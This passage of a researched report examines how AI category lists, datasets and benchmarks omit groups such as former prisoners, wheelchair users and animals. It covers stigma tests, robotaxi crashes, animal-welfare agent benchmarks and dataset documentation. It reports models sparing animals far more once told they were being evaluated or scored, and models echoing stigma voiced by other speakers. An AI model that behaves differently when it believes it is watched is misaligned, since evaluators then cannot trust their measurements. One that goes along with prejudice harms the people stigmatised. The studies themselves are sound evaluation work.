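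The tools' makers disclose some of these limits. Meta says that it optimised Llama Guard 4 for English and expects developers to test it themselves in other languages. MLCommons publishes AILuminate results for English and French.

### Can a model recognise a harm that nobody listed?

A developer could reply that today's language models don't depend on these lists. Unlike a street detector, which learns only from its labels, a language model is trained on memoirs by former prisoners, research on their job prospects and arguments about how to treat them. It can also apply a general principle, such as avoiding harm to others, and work out that the landlord's notice violates it.

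Laboratories now write such principles. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the company needs to stop its models from causing serious harm "to users or others", and it does not list who the others are. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, rewritten in January 2026, relies more on explaining values and reasons than on fixed rules. Both documents improve on a closed list, because a model trained on either has at least some reason to consider a former prisoner.

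The principles don't settle every case. OpenAI's document also contains specific rules, and the commentator Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists one from the February 2025 version against hateful content directed at "protected groups". If a model doesn't count former prisoners as a protected group, it has to decide whether the notice does serious harm and also give weight to the landlord's request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue independently. Models follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, so the landlord's instruction counts for more if no rule covers former prisoners.

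The best evidence on whether models recognise such harms comes from *SDARE-Bench* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of stigma. *SDARE-Bench* used language models to write everyday requests and group conversations that each politely expressed one of 93 stigmas. Five safety classifiers flagged only 46 requests and 21 conversations, though a low count was to be expected because the researchers had asked for text without obvious warning signs. After further quality checks and a choice between rival versions of each item, the final benchmark had 1,138 requests and 1,388 conversations. When asked whether each item contained stigma, eight general-purpose models were right on an average of 69 percent of requests and 74 percent of conversations. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 89 and 98 percent.

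So a good general model can recognise much of what the safety classifiers let through, which supports the developer's reply. But when the models had to answer the requests, they often repeated the prejudice. In conversations where one speaker expressed a stigma and the other three supported it, an average of 97.5 percent of the models' responses expressed stigma too. A model may therefore be able to identify a remark as harmful when asked, but still go along with it in conversation. For former prisoners, how the model responds matters more than whether it can identify the harm when tested.

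All eight models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and several are small. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. Fong and colleagues also scored the replies with a classifier they had trained on 1,392 expert-annotated replies, so the 97.5 percent includes the classifier's mistakes.

Their study tests finished models, so it can't show how much the training lists contributed. A better experiment would train two copies of a model on the same written principles but mention criminal records in only one copy's preference guideline and refusal examples. If both copies treated former prisoners equally well, the missing category would matter little for models of that kind. Researchers could run the same comparison for veterans or people with facial scars. Studies of how refusals vary with the group a request mentions, such as *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large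 Language Models* (2025), already have suitable prompts.

The developer's reply is weakest for the parts of the system that are not large language models. A pretraining filter has to process billions of pages, so developers often use word lists and small classifiers that need very little compute. These tools can't reason from a principle about harm to others. They also filter the data before the larger model is trained on it, so they help determine what that model can learn about a group.

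## Where do animals stand?

If a robotaxi in the United States injures a pet, the official record can classify the injury as property damage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* defines the fields in these reports. It lists "Animal" as one of the things a vehicle can hit, but has no field for what happened to the animal.

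In November 2025, a driverless Waymo car travelling at 20 miles (32 kilometres) per hour hit a domestic animal in its lane in San Francisco. Waymo wrote in *Report 30270-13270* that the animal "sustained injuries". The same report lists the injury severity as "Property Damage. No Injured Reported".

### Who counts as injured?

This coding follows from the regulator's definitions. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as an impact with another road user or with property. Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, including any in which a vehicle hits a "vulnerable road user". The order defines a vulnerable road user as a person, and its examples include people in wheelchairs, a group that the nuScenes benchmark dropped.

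Waymo filed its report under the monthly requirement for property damage because a pet is not a person. If the car had had only a driver-assistance system, which needs an attentive driver, the company would not have had to report the collision. For those systems, the order requires a report only if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a vulnerable road user is hit, or an air bag goes off.

The wording is slightly ambiguous because the severity levels refer to "an involved party", which could in principle be a dog. But the order explains its criteria for deaths and hospital treatment in terms of "the person killed or injured", and Waymo evidently also read the form as referring to people.

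Wild animals have even less protection than pets. A raccoon usually belongs to nobody, so if a car kills one and isn't damaged, the order probably doesn't require a report. Many of the animals that cars hit will therefore never appear under "Animal".

Anyone can count the reports marked "Animal" in NHTSA's public files, but finding out how many of those animals were hurt requires reading the written narratives, which companies can ask to keep confidential. A count also can't show which company's cars are safest for animals, because companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

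Waymo publishes its mileage, so its overall crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), researchers read the narratives of crashes up to the end of 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The study sorts crashes into types such as "head-on" and "involved pedestrian", but has no type for animals. Its method would not suit animals anyway, because many drivers who run over a cat don't call the police.

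### The death of KitKat

Late on October 27, 2025, a Waymo car ran over KitKat, a cat who had lived for six years at Randa's Market, a shop in San Francisco. Mission Local (2025), a news site, reports that Waymo confirmed the death three days later and said the cat had "darted under" the car as it was pulling away. Two eyewitnesses disputed this, saying KitKat had stood in front of the car for about seven seconds before moving quickly beneath it. Waymo declined to release its video.

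Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, thought the car had almost certainly detected KitKat while he stood in front of it. Robotaxis have no sensors underneath because dirt would soon cover them, and Cummings said their software stops keeping track of anything the sensors can no longer detect. If she is right, a better label for cats would not have saved KitKat. The failure resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software kept discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. In 2023, a robotaxi from another company, Cruise, failed to detect a woman pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet (six metres).

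A car might avoid such deaths without using categories if it waited whenever something disappeared close to it and didn't reappear. But false alarms would tempt engineers to limit this rule to living things, and the car would then need categories again, as it does for emergency braking.

Labels may still have played a part in KitKat's death. Cummings also asked whether Waymo had trained its vision system adequately on cats, dogs and small children by day and night. Another academic thought the company had probably not trained the car properly to react to an animal in front of it. Neither had access to Waymo's training data.

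Mission Local points out that human drivers probably hit more than a million animals a year on US roads, and that they had killed at least a dozen pedestrians in San Francisco in 2025. The animal total is weak evidence of whether humans or robotaxis are safer for animals, because people drive far more miles. But in KitKat's case, a person who had seen a cat go under the car could have remembered it and checked before driving off.

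KitKat's death was also hard to classify for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that keeps a public database of AI incidents. Its entry, *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat*, counts the death as an incident because it harmed the community and the shop's property, and lists the type of harm as "psychological". An AI system generated this explanation and the OECD does not present it as an official view, but it follows from a definition of harm that covers people, property and the environment. By the same reasoning, the death of a stray that nobody knew might not qualify.

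### Grey kittens at night

In October 2026, Tesla cited pet safety as a reason to limit its robotaxi service. The company extended its hours in Austin, Texas, from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night. Potter quotes his example of "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, which need contrast to distinguish an animal from the road.

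Musk made his remarks shortly before the EU was due to vote, on October 6, on approving the same camera-only system, according to *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* (Popa, 2026). About a week later, he called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting an update meant to help Tesla's robotaxis detect animals in difficult conditions at night, according to *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers' as robotaxi rivals clash* (Price, 2026).

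A rival's insult is poor evidence about Waymo, and an announcement doesn't show that Tesla's update works. A fair test would measure how often each company's cars fail to detect animals of various sizes and colours on the same dark street. Still, Tesla's decision shows that a company can take animals into account even when no crash-reporting rule covers their injuries. But Musk spoke of pets, and cars trained to avoid kittens might do little to protect rats or pigeons.

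### What language models say about animals

Chatbots advise people on farming, pest control and food, and they increasingly act as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. Researchers have mostly tested how chatbots treat animals by asking them questions. In an early study from 2022, Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, including the philosopher Peter Singer, used systematic prompts to document speciesist bias in language models that are now long out of date. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species.

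*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) describes several later tests. In AnimalHarmBench, models answer questions about many kinds of harm to animals, and another language model scores the answers. ANIMA scores moral reasoning about animals on 13 dimensions, and MANTA tests whether a model keeps its position through three rounds of pressure. A related test, MORU, covers moral reasoning about humans and digital minds, which includes AI systems as possible subjects of moral concern.

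*Speciesism in AI* (2025) presents SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 statements that express prejudice against animals of 44 species. More than half concern animals raised for meat, and others concern hunting, fur and leather. Models first classify each statement as speciesist or not, then as morally wrong or acceptable. They identified speciesist statements but rarely classified them as morally wrong. A language model generated the statements from human examples. The statements reflect attitudes in the English-speaking West, so the results may not hold for other cultures.

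All these tests measure what a model writes. To measure actions, Brazilek and colleagues made ten models work as travel agents with tools for finding and buying tickets. In one of the 13 scenarios, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. Two of the seven options are a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and the other five, such as a flamenco show, don't harm animals. The team varied prices, ratings and the order of the options.

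An agent that chose at random would avoid the harmful options 65 percent of the time. None of the ten models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7 percent, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 19 percent. When the instructions described the travel company as caring about people, animals and places, every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points.

Scoring worse than chance is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to be the closest match to the customer's request. An agent that ignored animals completely would pick that option nearly every time and score close to zero, so even 19 percent might reflect some restraint. The researchers acknowledge this problem and propose to find out what human travel agents would book.

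Across the ten models, agents avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2 percent. The researchers used web searches, news and Wikipedia to estimate how much of the public discussion of each activity concerned animal welfare. Models avoided an activity more often when welfare made up a larger share of that discussion (a rank correlation of 0.58). This result is rough because there were only 13 scenarios, but it suggests that models may protect the animals whose treatment people already argue about.

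### What is an animal worth in fuel?

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models will use extra fuel to avoid harming animals. Nine models each drove a pair of tractors in a text-based farming game. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, usually using 2 units of fuel from a tank of 208. Hitting a rock used up 10 units and damaged the tractor. Every model avoided at least 99 percent of rocks, so all nine could compare the consequences of the two options.

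Only one of the two versions of the instructions said that the drivers' score depended partly on their "morality", and it did not define the term. Neither version mentioned animals as something to protect. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which each model drove over the obstacle.

| Model | Animals, morality mentioned | Hay bales, morality mentioned | Animals, morality not mentioned |
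|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4 | 70 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9 | 1 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4 | 92 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5 | 95 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4 | 97 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8 | 100 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7 | 100 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Small | 88.8 | 100 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8 | 99 | 98.8 |

Most of the models evidently include animals in their idea of morality, since they spared animals far more often than hay bales, but they acted on it only when the instructions mentioned morality. Without that line, Claude Haiku 4.5 described a pig as "just an obstacle". The line also had much less effect when the instructions included four more points about how to drive the tractor. With those points added, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 failed to spare animals rose from about 3 to 18 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from about 4 to 39 percent.

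The team then told two models that their treatment of animals would be scored. Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19.0 to 0.6 percent and Haiku 4.5's from 7.5 to 0.4 percent. Telling them only that they were being evaluated lowered the rates much less, to 10.1 and 5.8 percent. This is direct evidence that naming a kind of victim can change what a system does. But these instructions were given to finished models, and a category in the training data might have a weaker or more lasting effect.

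Price mattered too. At 2 units of fuel, Sonnet 5 drove over 17.8 percent of the animals it met, and at 8 units, 38.7 percent. The elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in that rate for a 1 percent rise in price, is

ln(38.7 / 17.8) / ln(8 / 2) ≈ 0.56

Doubling what Sonnet 5 had to give up to spare an animal made it about 1.5 times as likely to drive over one. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared at least 95 percent of animals when it had to give up the most.

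All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. If each model were equally likely to favour either group, all nine would agree only 0.4 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁹), though models trained on similar text are not independent. Every model drove over boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that models see farmed animals as valuable property. Alternatively, models may associate boars with danger or crop damage. SpeciesismBench found the opposite pattern in writing, where models tended to justify harm to farmed animals but not to others. The two results are compatible if models accept killing a pig for food but not running one over with a tractor.

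The test is a text game, and a model might be more or less careful with a real tractor. Some models' responses included the remark that no real animal would suffer. Both this test and the travel test come from teams led by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that wants AI systems to care about animals. The scoring uses no human or AI judges, which limits the room for bias, but the researchers still chose the scenarios and what counts as harm.

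### Animals in the safety rules

Safety rules for language models mention animals, usually as possible victims of cruelty. Llama Guard's category for violent crime includes unlawful violence toward animals, with animal abuse as the example. Because the violence must be unlawful, the category leaves out whatever the law permits in farming, hunting and pest control. It covers a request for help with torturing a dog but not a request to design the smallest legal cage for hens.

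Anthropic's usage policy mentions abuse of animals. In its constitution for Claude, the company goes further and asks the model to consider the interests of non-human beings that matter morally, which could include farmed and wild animals as well as pets, but leaves Claude to judge how much weight those interests deserve. OpenAI's *Model Spec* does not specify whether animals are among the "others" it is meant to protect from serious harm.

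Governments have begun to use broader terms. Brazilek and colleagues write in their paper on travel agents that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists risk to "non-human welfare" as a systemic risk. The code doesn't require developers to use any particular test for this risk.

### Should developers widen the list?

One argument for naming animals is that leaving them out takes a side. Recording a dog's broken leg as property damage on a crash form implies that the injury matters only to the owner. Many people would reject that assumption if it were stated, but nobody has to defend it because it isn't. The same applies to a chatbot test that gives equal marks to a cruel answer and a kind one. On this view, developers can't avoid making a moral choice, so they should at least make it openly.

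The opposing argument is that developers have no mandate to settle moral disputes for everyone else. People disagree about meat, hunting and zoos. Bullfighting is legal in Seville, and a customer who asks for a bullfight ticket might reasonably resent an agent that books a flamenco show instead. Since a few companies' models serve more than a billion people, a developer that widened its list could impose a minority's ethics on many of them. Following the law and majority opinion would at least tie the list to something the public can change.

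That rule would not justify leaving animals out altogether, since laws in many countries forbid cruelty to them. But it is unclear how the rule applies beyond cruelty. Brazilek and colleagues cite research in which tourists expressed concern for animals in surveys but still chose attractions that harmed them. A developer would therefore steer customers away from a camel ride or book it for them, depending on whether the developer followed surveys or purchases.

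People disagree less about what to record than about how an AI system should behave. A hunter and a vegan could both accept a crash form with a field for injured animals, because they could record an injury without agreeing on how much it matters. They would probably disagree about whether an AI agent should refuse to book a hunting trip. A developer could also measure how its models treat farmed and wild animals and publish the results without changing the models, which would give critics on either side figures to argue about.

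## Would a datasheet have revealed the omission?

A good datasheet for nuScenes would have listed wheelchair users among the labelled classes, but whoever filled it in could have answered every question honestly without mentioning that the detection benchmark leaves wheelchair users out. A datasheet is a structured document that records a dataset's creation, contents and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and test results.

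### What the forms ask

Most of the roughly 50 questions in a datasheet concern what is in the data, such as how many instances there are, where they came from, what labels they have and who may use them. Only a few could reveal that something is missing.

If a dataset relates to people, its datasheet includes a question about which subpopulations the dataset identifies, "e.g., by age, gender", and how common each one is. A later wording adds disability status. The nuScenes team could have answered with its counts of adults, children and wheelchair users. Creators whose data does not relate to people may skip the question, so it never prompts anyone to think about animals.

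Another question covers information missing from individual instances, but it explicitly excludes information the creators removed on purpose. A separate question about cleaning and labelling mentions "removal of instances", so it is more likely to reveal a deliberate deletion.

Datasheets have no question requesting the instructions given to annotators, but two later formats cover them. The template in *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) has 31 themes, including labeller instructions, exclusion criteria and attributes missing from the dataset. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a format for data labelled by crowd workers, includes a request for the precise instructions and a question about how individual answers became final labels. A reader who has the instructions can find rules that merge categories, such as the one in Cityscapes that labels a wheelchair user as a "rider".

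*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed data statements for language data, which cover the people behind the labels. The current version, which McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, calls for a description of the speakers, the annotators and whoever wrote the guideline. It also tells creators to state what they don't know, so a reader can distinguish a dataset with no elderly speakers from one whose creators never recorded age.

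Datasheets and Data Cards both have a place to list unsuitable uses, where a team could write that the benchmark shouldn't be used to test detection of wheelchair users. But the team would have to notice the problem first. *CrowdWorkSheets* comes closest to prompting that, with a question about which communities a trained model may affect and whether they are represented among the annotators. For a driving dataset, this question covers whether wheelchair users drew any of the bounding boxes, but not whether the schema had a class for them.

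| Omission | Where it could come to light | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Missing category | Attributes missing from the dataset (Data Cards) | The team has to think of the category first |
| Merged category | Annotator instructions (Data Cards, *CrowdWorkSheets*) | The reader has to check the definition of every class |
| Dropped category | Removal of instances (datasheets); exclusion criteria (Data Cards) | Someone may drop it later, in a benchmark with no form of its own |
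| Partial coverage | Errors and sources of noise (datasheets) | The team has to have measured coverage |
| Substituted target | Description of the label, read beside the dataset's purpose (datasheets) | The team may consider the label a good measure |

Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not prove that labels measure what they are meant to, but that it may contain enough information to show that they don't. A datasheet for the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have stated that the purpose was to find patients who need extra care and that the label was next year's costs. A doctor who read both might have objected, even if the developers saw nothing to report.

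### Two documents about nuScenes

The omission in nuScenes was already public. Caesar and colleagues published the class mapping and the cut-off in their supplement, and put the taxonomy and annotation instructions online. These documents cover most of what a datasheet would have disclosed about the classes, yet Liu and colleagues missed the wheelchair class when they reviewed earlier datasets.

A datasheet might even have given people false reassurance. It would have described the nuScenes dataset, which has a wheelchair class, rather than the separate benchmark built on it. An engineer who read that nuScenes has labels for wheelchair users could reasonably assume that a detector with a high score had learned something from them.

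Documentation can also fail by contradicting itself. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that appeared later on a personal website, uses a template updated in November 2024. One table in the card gives separate counts of boxes for wheelchair users, children and adults. But a later section, on which groups of people appear in the data, says that the "potential use of wheelchairs" by disabled adults is "not explicitly categorized" and marks age as "Not annotated".

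The card's author may have meant formal demographic data, since annotators did not record anyone's age in years and a person in a wheelchair is not necessarily disabled. But someone who read only the part about people would conclude that nuScenes does not label children and adults separately. The card usefully links to the annotator instructions but doesn't mention the ten-class benchmark. It also has no field for unsuitable uses, although the template that Pushkarna and colleagues published in 2022 had one. How often other cards contain such mistakes cannot be inferred from this one.

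The same card also lists how many laser points annotators assigned to each class, which is hard to find elsewhere. Dividing by the number of boxes gives about 24 points for a wheelchair user, 10 for an adult and 5 for a child. The wheelchair users may have been closer to the car, but the figures suggest that the sensors picked them up well and that this class was difficult for some reason other than a shortage of laser points.

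### How people use the forms

Much of the documentation that these formats call for does not exist. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, on March 16, 2023. Only 7,433 of them, or 31 percent, had a dataset card with anything written in it. But these accounted for 95 percent of downloads, so someone who downloads a dataset will usually find a card.

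The platform suggests five sections for a card. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 percent had text in all five, compared with 7.9 percent of those that nobody had downloaded. Yang and colleagues found sections by matching the exact wording of their titles, so they will have missed some that had different headings. The link with popularity also doesn't show that documentation attracts users, because well-funded teams may produce both better cards and more useful data.

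In the top 100 cards, authors wrote least in the section where an omission would most naturally appear. The section on social impact, biases and other limitations took up 2.1 percent of the text, compared with 36.2 percent for the description of the data and 33.6 percent for its structure. A short section can still be a good one, since a sentence such as "we did not label wheelchair users" is enough to disclose an omission. But when authors did write about bias, a typical remark was that fewer than half of the speakers in a set of recordings were women. This is useful, but it concerns a group that the authors had already counted.

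These figures are more than three years old, and the number of datasets was doubling every 18 weeks at the time, so the overall picture may well have changed.

Interviews help explain why people leave so much out. In *Understanding ML Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger and colleagues (2022) asked 14 people at a large technology company to fill in all 51 datasheet questions for a dataset they had worked with, and interviewed each person before and after. The participants disliked the length, wanted software to fill in as much as possible, and did not see what the questions had to do with responsible AI. The last problem is more serious, because someone who treats the question about subpopulations as routine paperwork will probably list only the groups in the file.

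The test put datasheets at some disadvantage. The participants received a 15-page Word document, whereas Gebru and colleagues expect teams to adapt the questions to their own work. Ten of the 14 also chose data that changes continuously, which datasheets were not designed for.

For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (2022), Chang and Custis interviewed 24 practitioners and concluded that organisations first need to settle why, how and what they document. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites an interview study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found that the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

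The best evidence for datasheets comes from an experiment by Boyd, which Heger and colleagues describe. Data scientists and engineers received a dataset and an imaginary purpose for it, and thought aloud as they worked. Those who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often. Boyd had written the datasheet for the study, so it was probably better than most, and noticing a problem is easier than persuading an employer to fix it. But the result suggests that people who read a good datasheet use it.

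Recent proposals focus on grading the documents. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) presents automated scoring of dataset papers, in which the grader must record where and why the paper supports each judgement. *AI Data Development* (2025) includes a rubric that awards 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. Such scores could discourage empty forms and copied text. They are less likely to expose an omission, because a team can state its purpose clearly and still use labels that leave out some of the people affected.

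### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some documentation, but it doesn't explicitly require developers to include the label schema. Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the system's purpose. They must also look for biases that could affect people's health, safety or rights, and identify data gaps that prevent them from complying.

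The technical documentation for these systems has to cover labelling procedures, and the Act uses the word "datasheets" for part of it. A regulator could reasonably take this requirement to include the list of labels. But the documentation is for the authorities, so an outside researcher or a disability group would not normally see it.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 10 to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively.

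Wheelchair users and animals, two of the groups in the driving examples, gain little from Article 10. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, which come under the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles, so wheelchair users on a crossing depend on whatever those rules require. Animals gain nothing even where the article does apply, because its standard of representativeness refers to "persons or groups of persons".

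Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have different duties. Annex XI of the Act requires them to document where training data came from, its main characteristics and the methods used to detect bias (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2024, *SoUnD Framework*). Since August 2025, developers of new models have also had to publish a summary of their training content using the Commission's template. The template covers the kinds of data and their main sources, such as public datasets, scraped websites and text generated by other models. Developers don't have to include the guideline for people who compare answers, or the hazard taxonomy. A former prisoner could therefore read a complete summary and still not know whether the safety labels cover insults against people with criminal records.

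Most of a language model's training text has no labels, which creates a different problem for documentation. Díaz and colleagues explain that auditors can use labels to decide which features to check, and that without labels it is harder to know where to begin. They suggest starting with age, gender, and race or ethnicity. This order is sensible for many purposes, but an auditor who stopped after those three would not have checked for disability.

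### Cheap, but often too late

Documentation takes very little work compared with labelling. One team that worked with Pushkarna and colleagues spent about 20 hours on its data card. Documentation lets outsiders find omissions that the creators missed or thought unimportant. Critics could work out what happened to wheelchair users in nuScenes because the nuScenes team had published its counts, its threshold and its table of classes, but they can't do the same for a company's private list.

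A good card can also prevent some of the damage from missing labels. Pushkarna and colleagues reproduce the card for a set of 100,000 photographs from Open Images in which annotators later drew boxes around every person they could see. The original labels had 357,870 boxes around people, about 79 percent of the 454,331 in the new labels. The card warns engineers who combine this set with the rest of Open Images to take negative examples of people only from images marked as containing none. Following this advice avoids training a detector to treat unlabelled people as background. The card also explains that the set has no label for non-binary people because annotators cannot see someone's gender identity in a photograph, so even readers who disagree can see that the omission was deliberate.

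The main objection is that teams usually fill in these forms when the choices are already fixed. Both case studies that Pushkarna and colleagues describe began after the dataset was finished. In the first, reviewers saw from the card that about 40 percent of the age labels were "unknown" and could not tell whether this was acceptable. The team traced many of these labels to figures that were very small in the image and added an analysis of box sizes to the card, but the labels stayed "unknown".

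The second case went better. The team had collected biographies from Wikipedia to test how translation software handles gender. Writing the card made them reconsider how they had selected and reviewed the data, and they changed some design decisions and accepted a delay. They also said the comments they received would have been useful at the design stage. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading all the questions before collecting any data, and McMillan-Major and Bender advise drafting the answers then too, partly because people forget the reasons for their decisions.

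Dataset creators also have incentives to write as little as possible. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may expose a company to legal risk, and they found that product teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped together. The researchers spread such questions through the form and, on lawyers' advice, replaced questions about compliance with factual ones. Pushkarna and colleagues saw data card authors write "N/A" when they were unsure, or copy the card of a similar dataset and leave in answers that were wrong for their own. Copying can spread an omission from one dataset's documentation to the next, even if nobody intends to hide it.

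How much a late discovery matters depends on the omission. If a team finds while writing its datasheet that a category was never labelled, it will probably just note the limitation, because fixing it would require new labelling. If the category was labelled but later dropped, the team could restore it the same week. One more datasheet question would have revealed the omission in nuScenes: which labelled classes does the evaluation leave out, and how does it score a detector that finds them?

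## How can a training pipeline find whom its categories leave out?

A team can find most omissions by comparing its categories with a list of affected people and animals that someone compiled without looking at those categories. Automated searches help, but many look for disagreements with the existing labels, so they can miss anyone the labels leave out. The table shows which omissions each method can find in a training pipeline, the series of steps that turns raw data into a finished model.

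| Method | Missing category | Merged category | Dropped category | Partial coverage | Substituted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an outside list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Second count of the same data | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Search of unlabelled regions | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slice discovery | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
| Multicalibration test | No | Yes | No | No | No |
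| Party-swap test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### A list from outside the schema

The law supplies part of the list, such as the vulnerable road users defined in the US crash-reporting order. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products, requires developers to argue in writing that their product is safe, and gives them long lists of things to consider. Incident records add cases that few people would have predicted, such as a cat that walks under a stationary robotaxi. All these sources have gaps. For example, crash reports miss many of the wild animals that cars hit, but a wildlife rescue centre would know about some of them.

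Affected people can name risks that no record contains. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) use the term "passive stakeholders" for people whom a system may affect substantially but who have no part in building or running it. Their method uses a table with a row for each kind of stakeholder and a column for each kind of fault, such as unrepresentative data or a poorly chosen label. Human participants and a language model read short invented scenarios and judge what harm each fault could do. The patterns of expected harm differed between the two settings the researchers tried, medical diagnosis and hiring, so a team shouldn't simply copy another product's table. The answers are only predictions, which someone still has to test. Animals can't take part, so a vet or an animal charity would have to fill in their rows.

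Researchers who check healthcare AI for unfairness seem to look mainly at legally protected groups. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. In 66 of them (90 percent), researchers grouped patients by demographic traits, nearly all of which are legally protected. Sex appeared in 49 studies, race or ethnicity in 47 and age in 26. Only 14 studies used socioeconomic traits such as income, and 10 used clinical traits such as the type of cancer. None used disability, even though many laws protect disabled people.

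The team also asked people about three tools under consideration at Stanford Health Care. It interviewed 20 people individually, among them patients, clinicians and developers, and held two focus groups of four patients each. One question was whether any groups were more likely to be harmed than others. The answers pointed to 11 groups, including these:

| Tool | What it predicts | Some of the groups at risk |
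|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Whether the next laboratory test will show a stable result | Patients on dialysis, blood thinners or chemotherapy |
| HeartRead | Whether a heart trace suggests a rare thickening of the heart muscle | Young Black athletes |
| SendOff | Whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days | Patients with limited English, no insurance or unstable housing |

A developer explained that a young Black athlete's healthy heart trace can look like a sign of disease when judged by standards for people of northern European ancestry. A patient who can't read the discharge instructions in English may take the wrong medicine and return to hospital, but none of the 73 studies grouped patients by their command of English.

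These concerns have not been measured as errors, and all three tools came from one hospital. Interviews can also miss groups. The clinician who worried about dialysis patients could think of no problem for racial minorities, but there may still be one. Mahamadou and colleagues do cite a measured failure of this kind, in a breast-cancer screening system that performed fairly across race, ethnicity and age but did worse on certain types of image and tumour.

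### Following each row through the pipeline

Next, the auditor gives each party on the list a row in a table and looks up what happens to that party at every stage of the pipeline. This is quick for nuScenes because its creators published both lists of classes.

| Party | Annotators' label | Benchmark class | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a cane | Adult | Pedestrian | Merged from the start |
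| Child | Child | Pedestrian | Merged in the benchmark |
| Wheelchair user | Wheelchair | None | Dropped |
| Dog | Animal | None | Merged, then dropped |
| Pedestrian visible only to the cameras | No box | None | Partial coverage |

A company's own table would need more columns for the annotation guideline, the labels that the training code loads, the weight of each class in the loss, and every benchmark. Software can fill in part of this table by counting each class at every stage. If a conversion script receives 503 wheelchair boxes and outputs none, it could halt until somebody records a reason.

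Each row has to name a specific group. Ahmed and colleagues point out that existing datasets of mobility aids record only that a wheelchair is present, not how it is built. A row for users of powered chairs would therefore show that the labels merge them with other wheelchair users, which a single row for "wheelchair users" would not reveal.

Onuoha and colleagues used this kind of comparison in their audit of safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French. They took their list of harms from the taxonomy of an outside professional association for trust and safety staff. Each row of the audit covered one language in one dataset and had 31 fields. With only one row per dataset, native text in one language could have hidden poor translations in another.

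An extra column can help an auditor find labels that record a substitute for what matters, though someone still has to question whether the two are interchangeable. For the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the auditor would write "illness" in the column for what matters and "next year's costs" in the column for what the label records.

### How many did the annotators miss?

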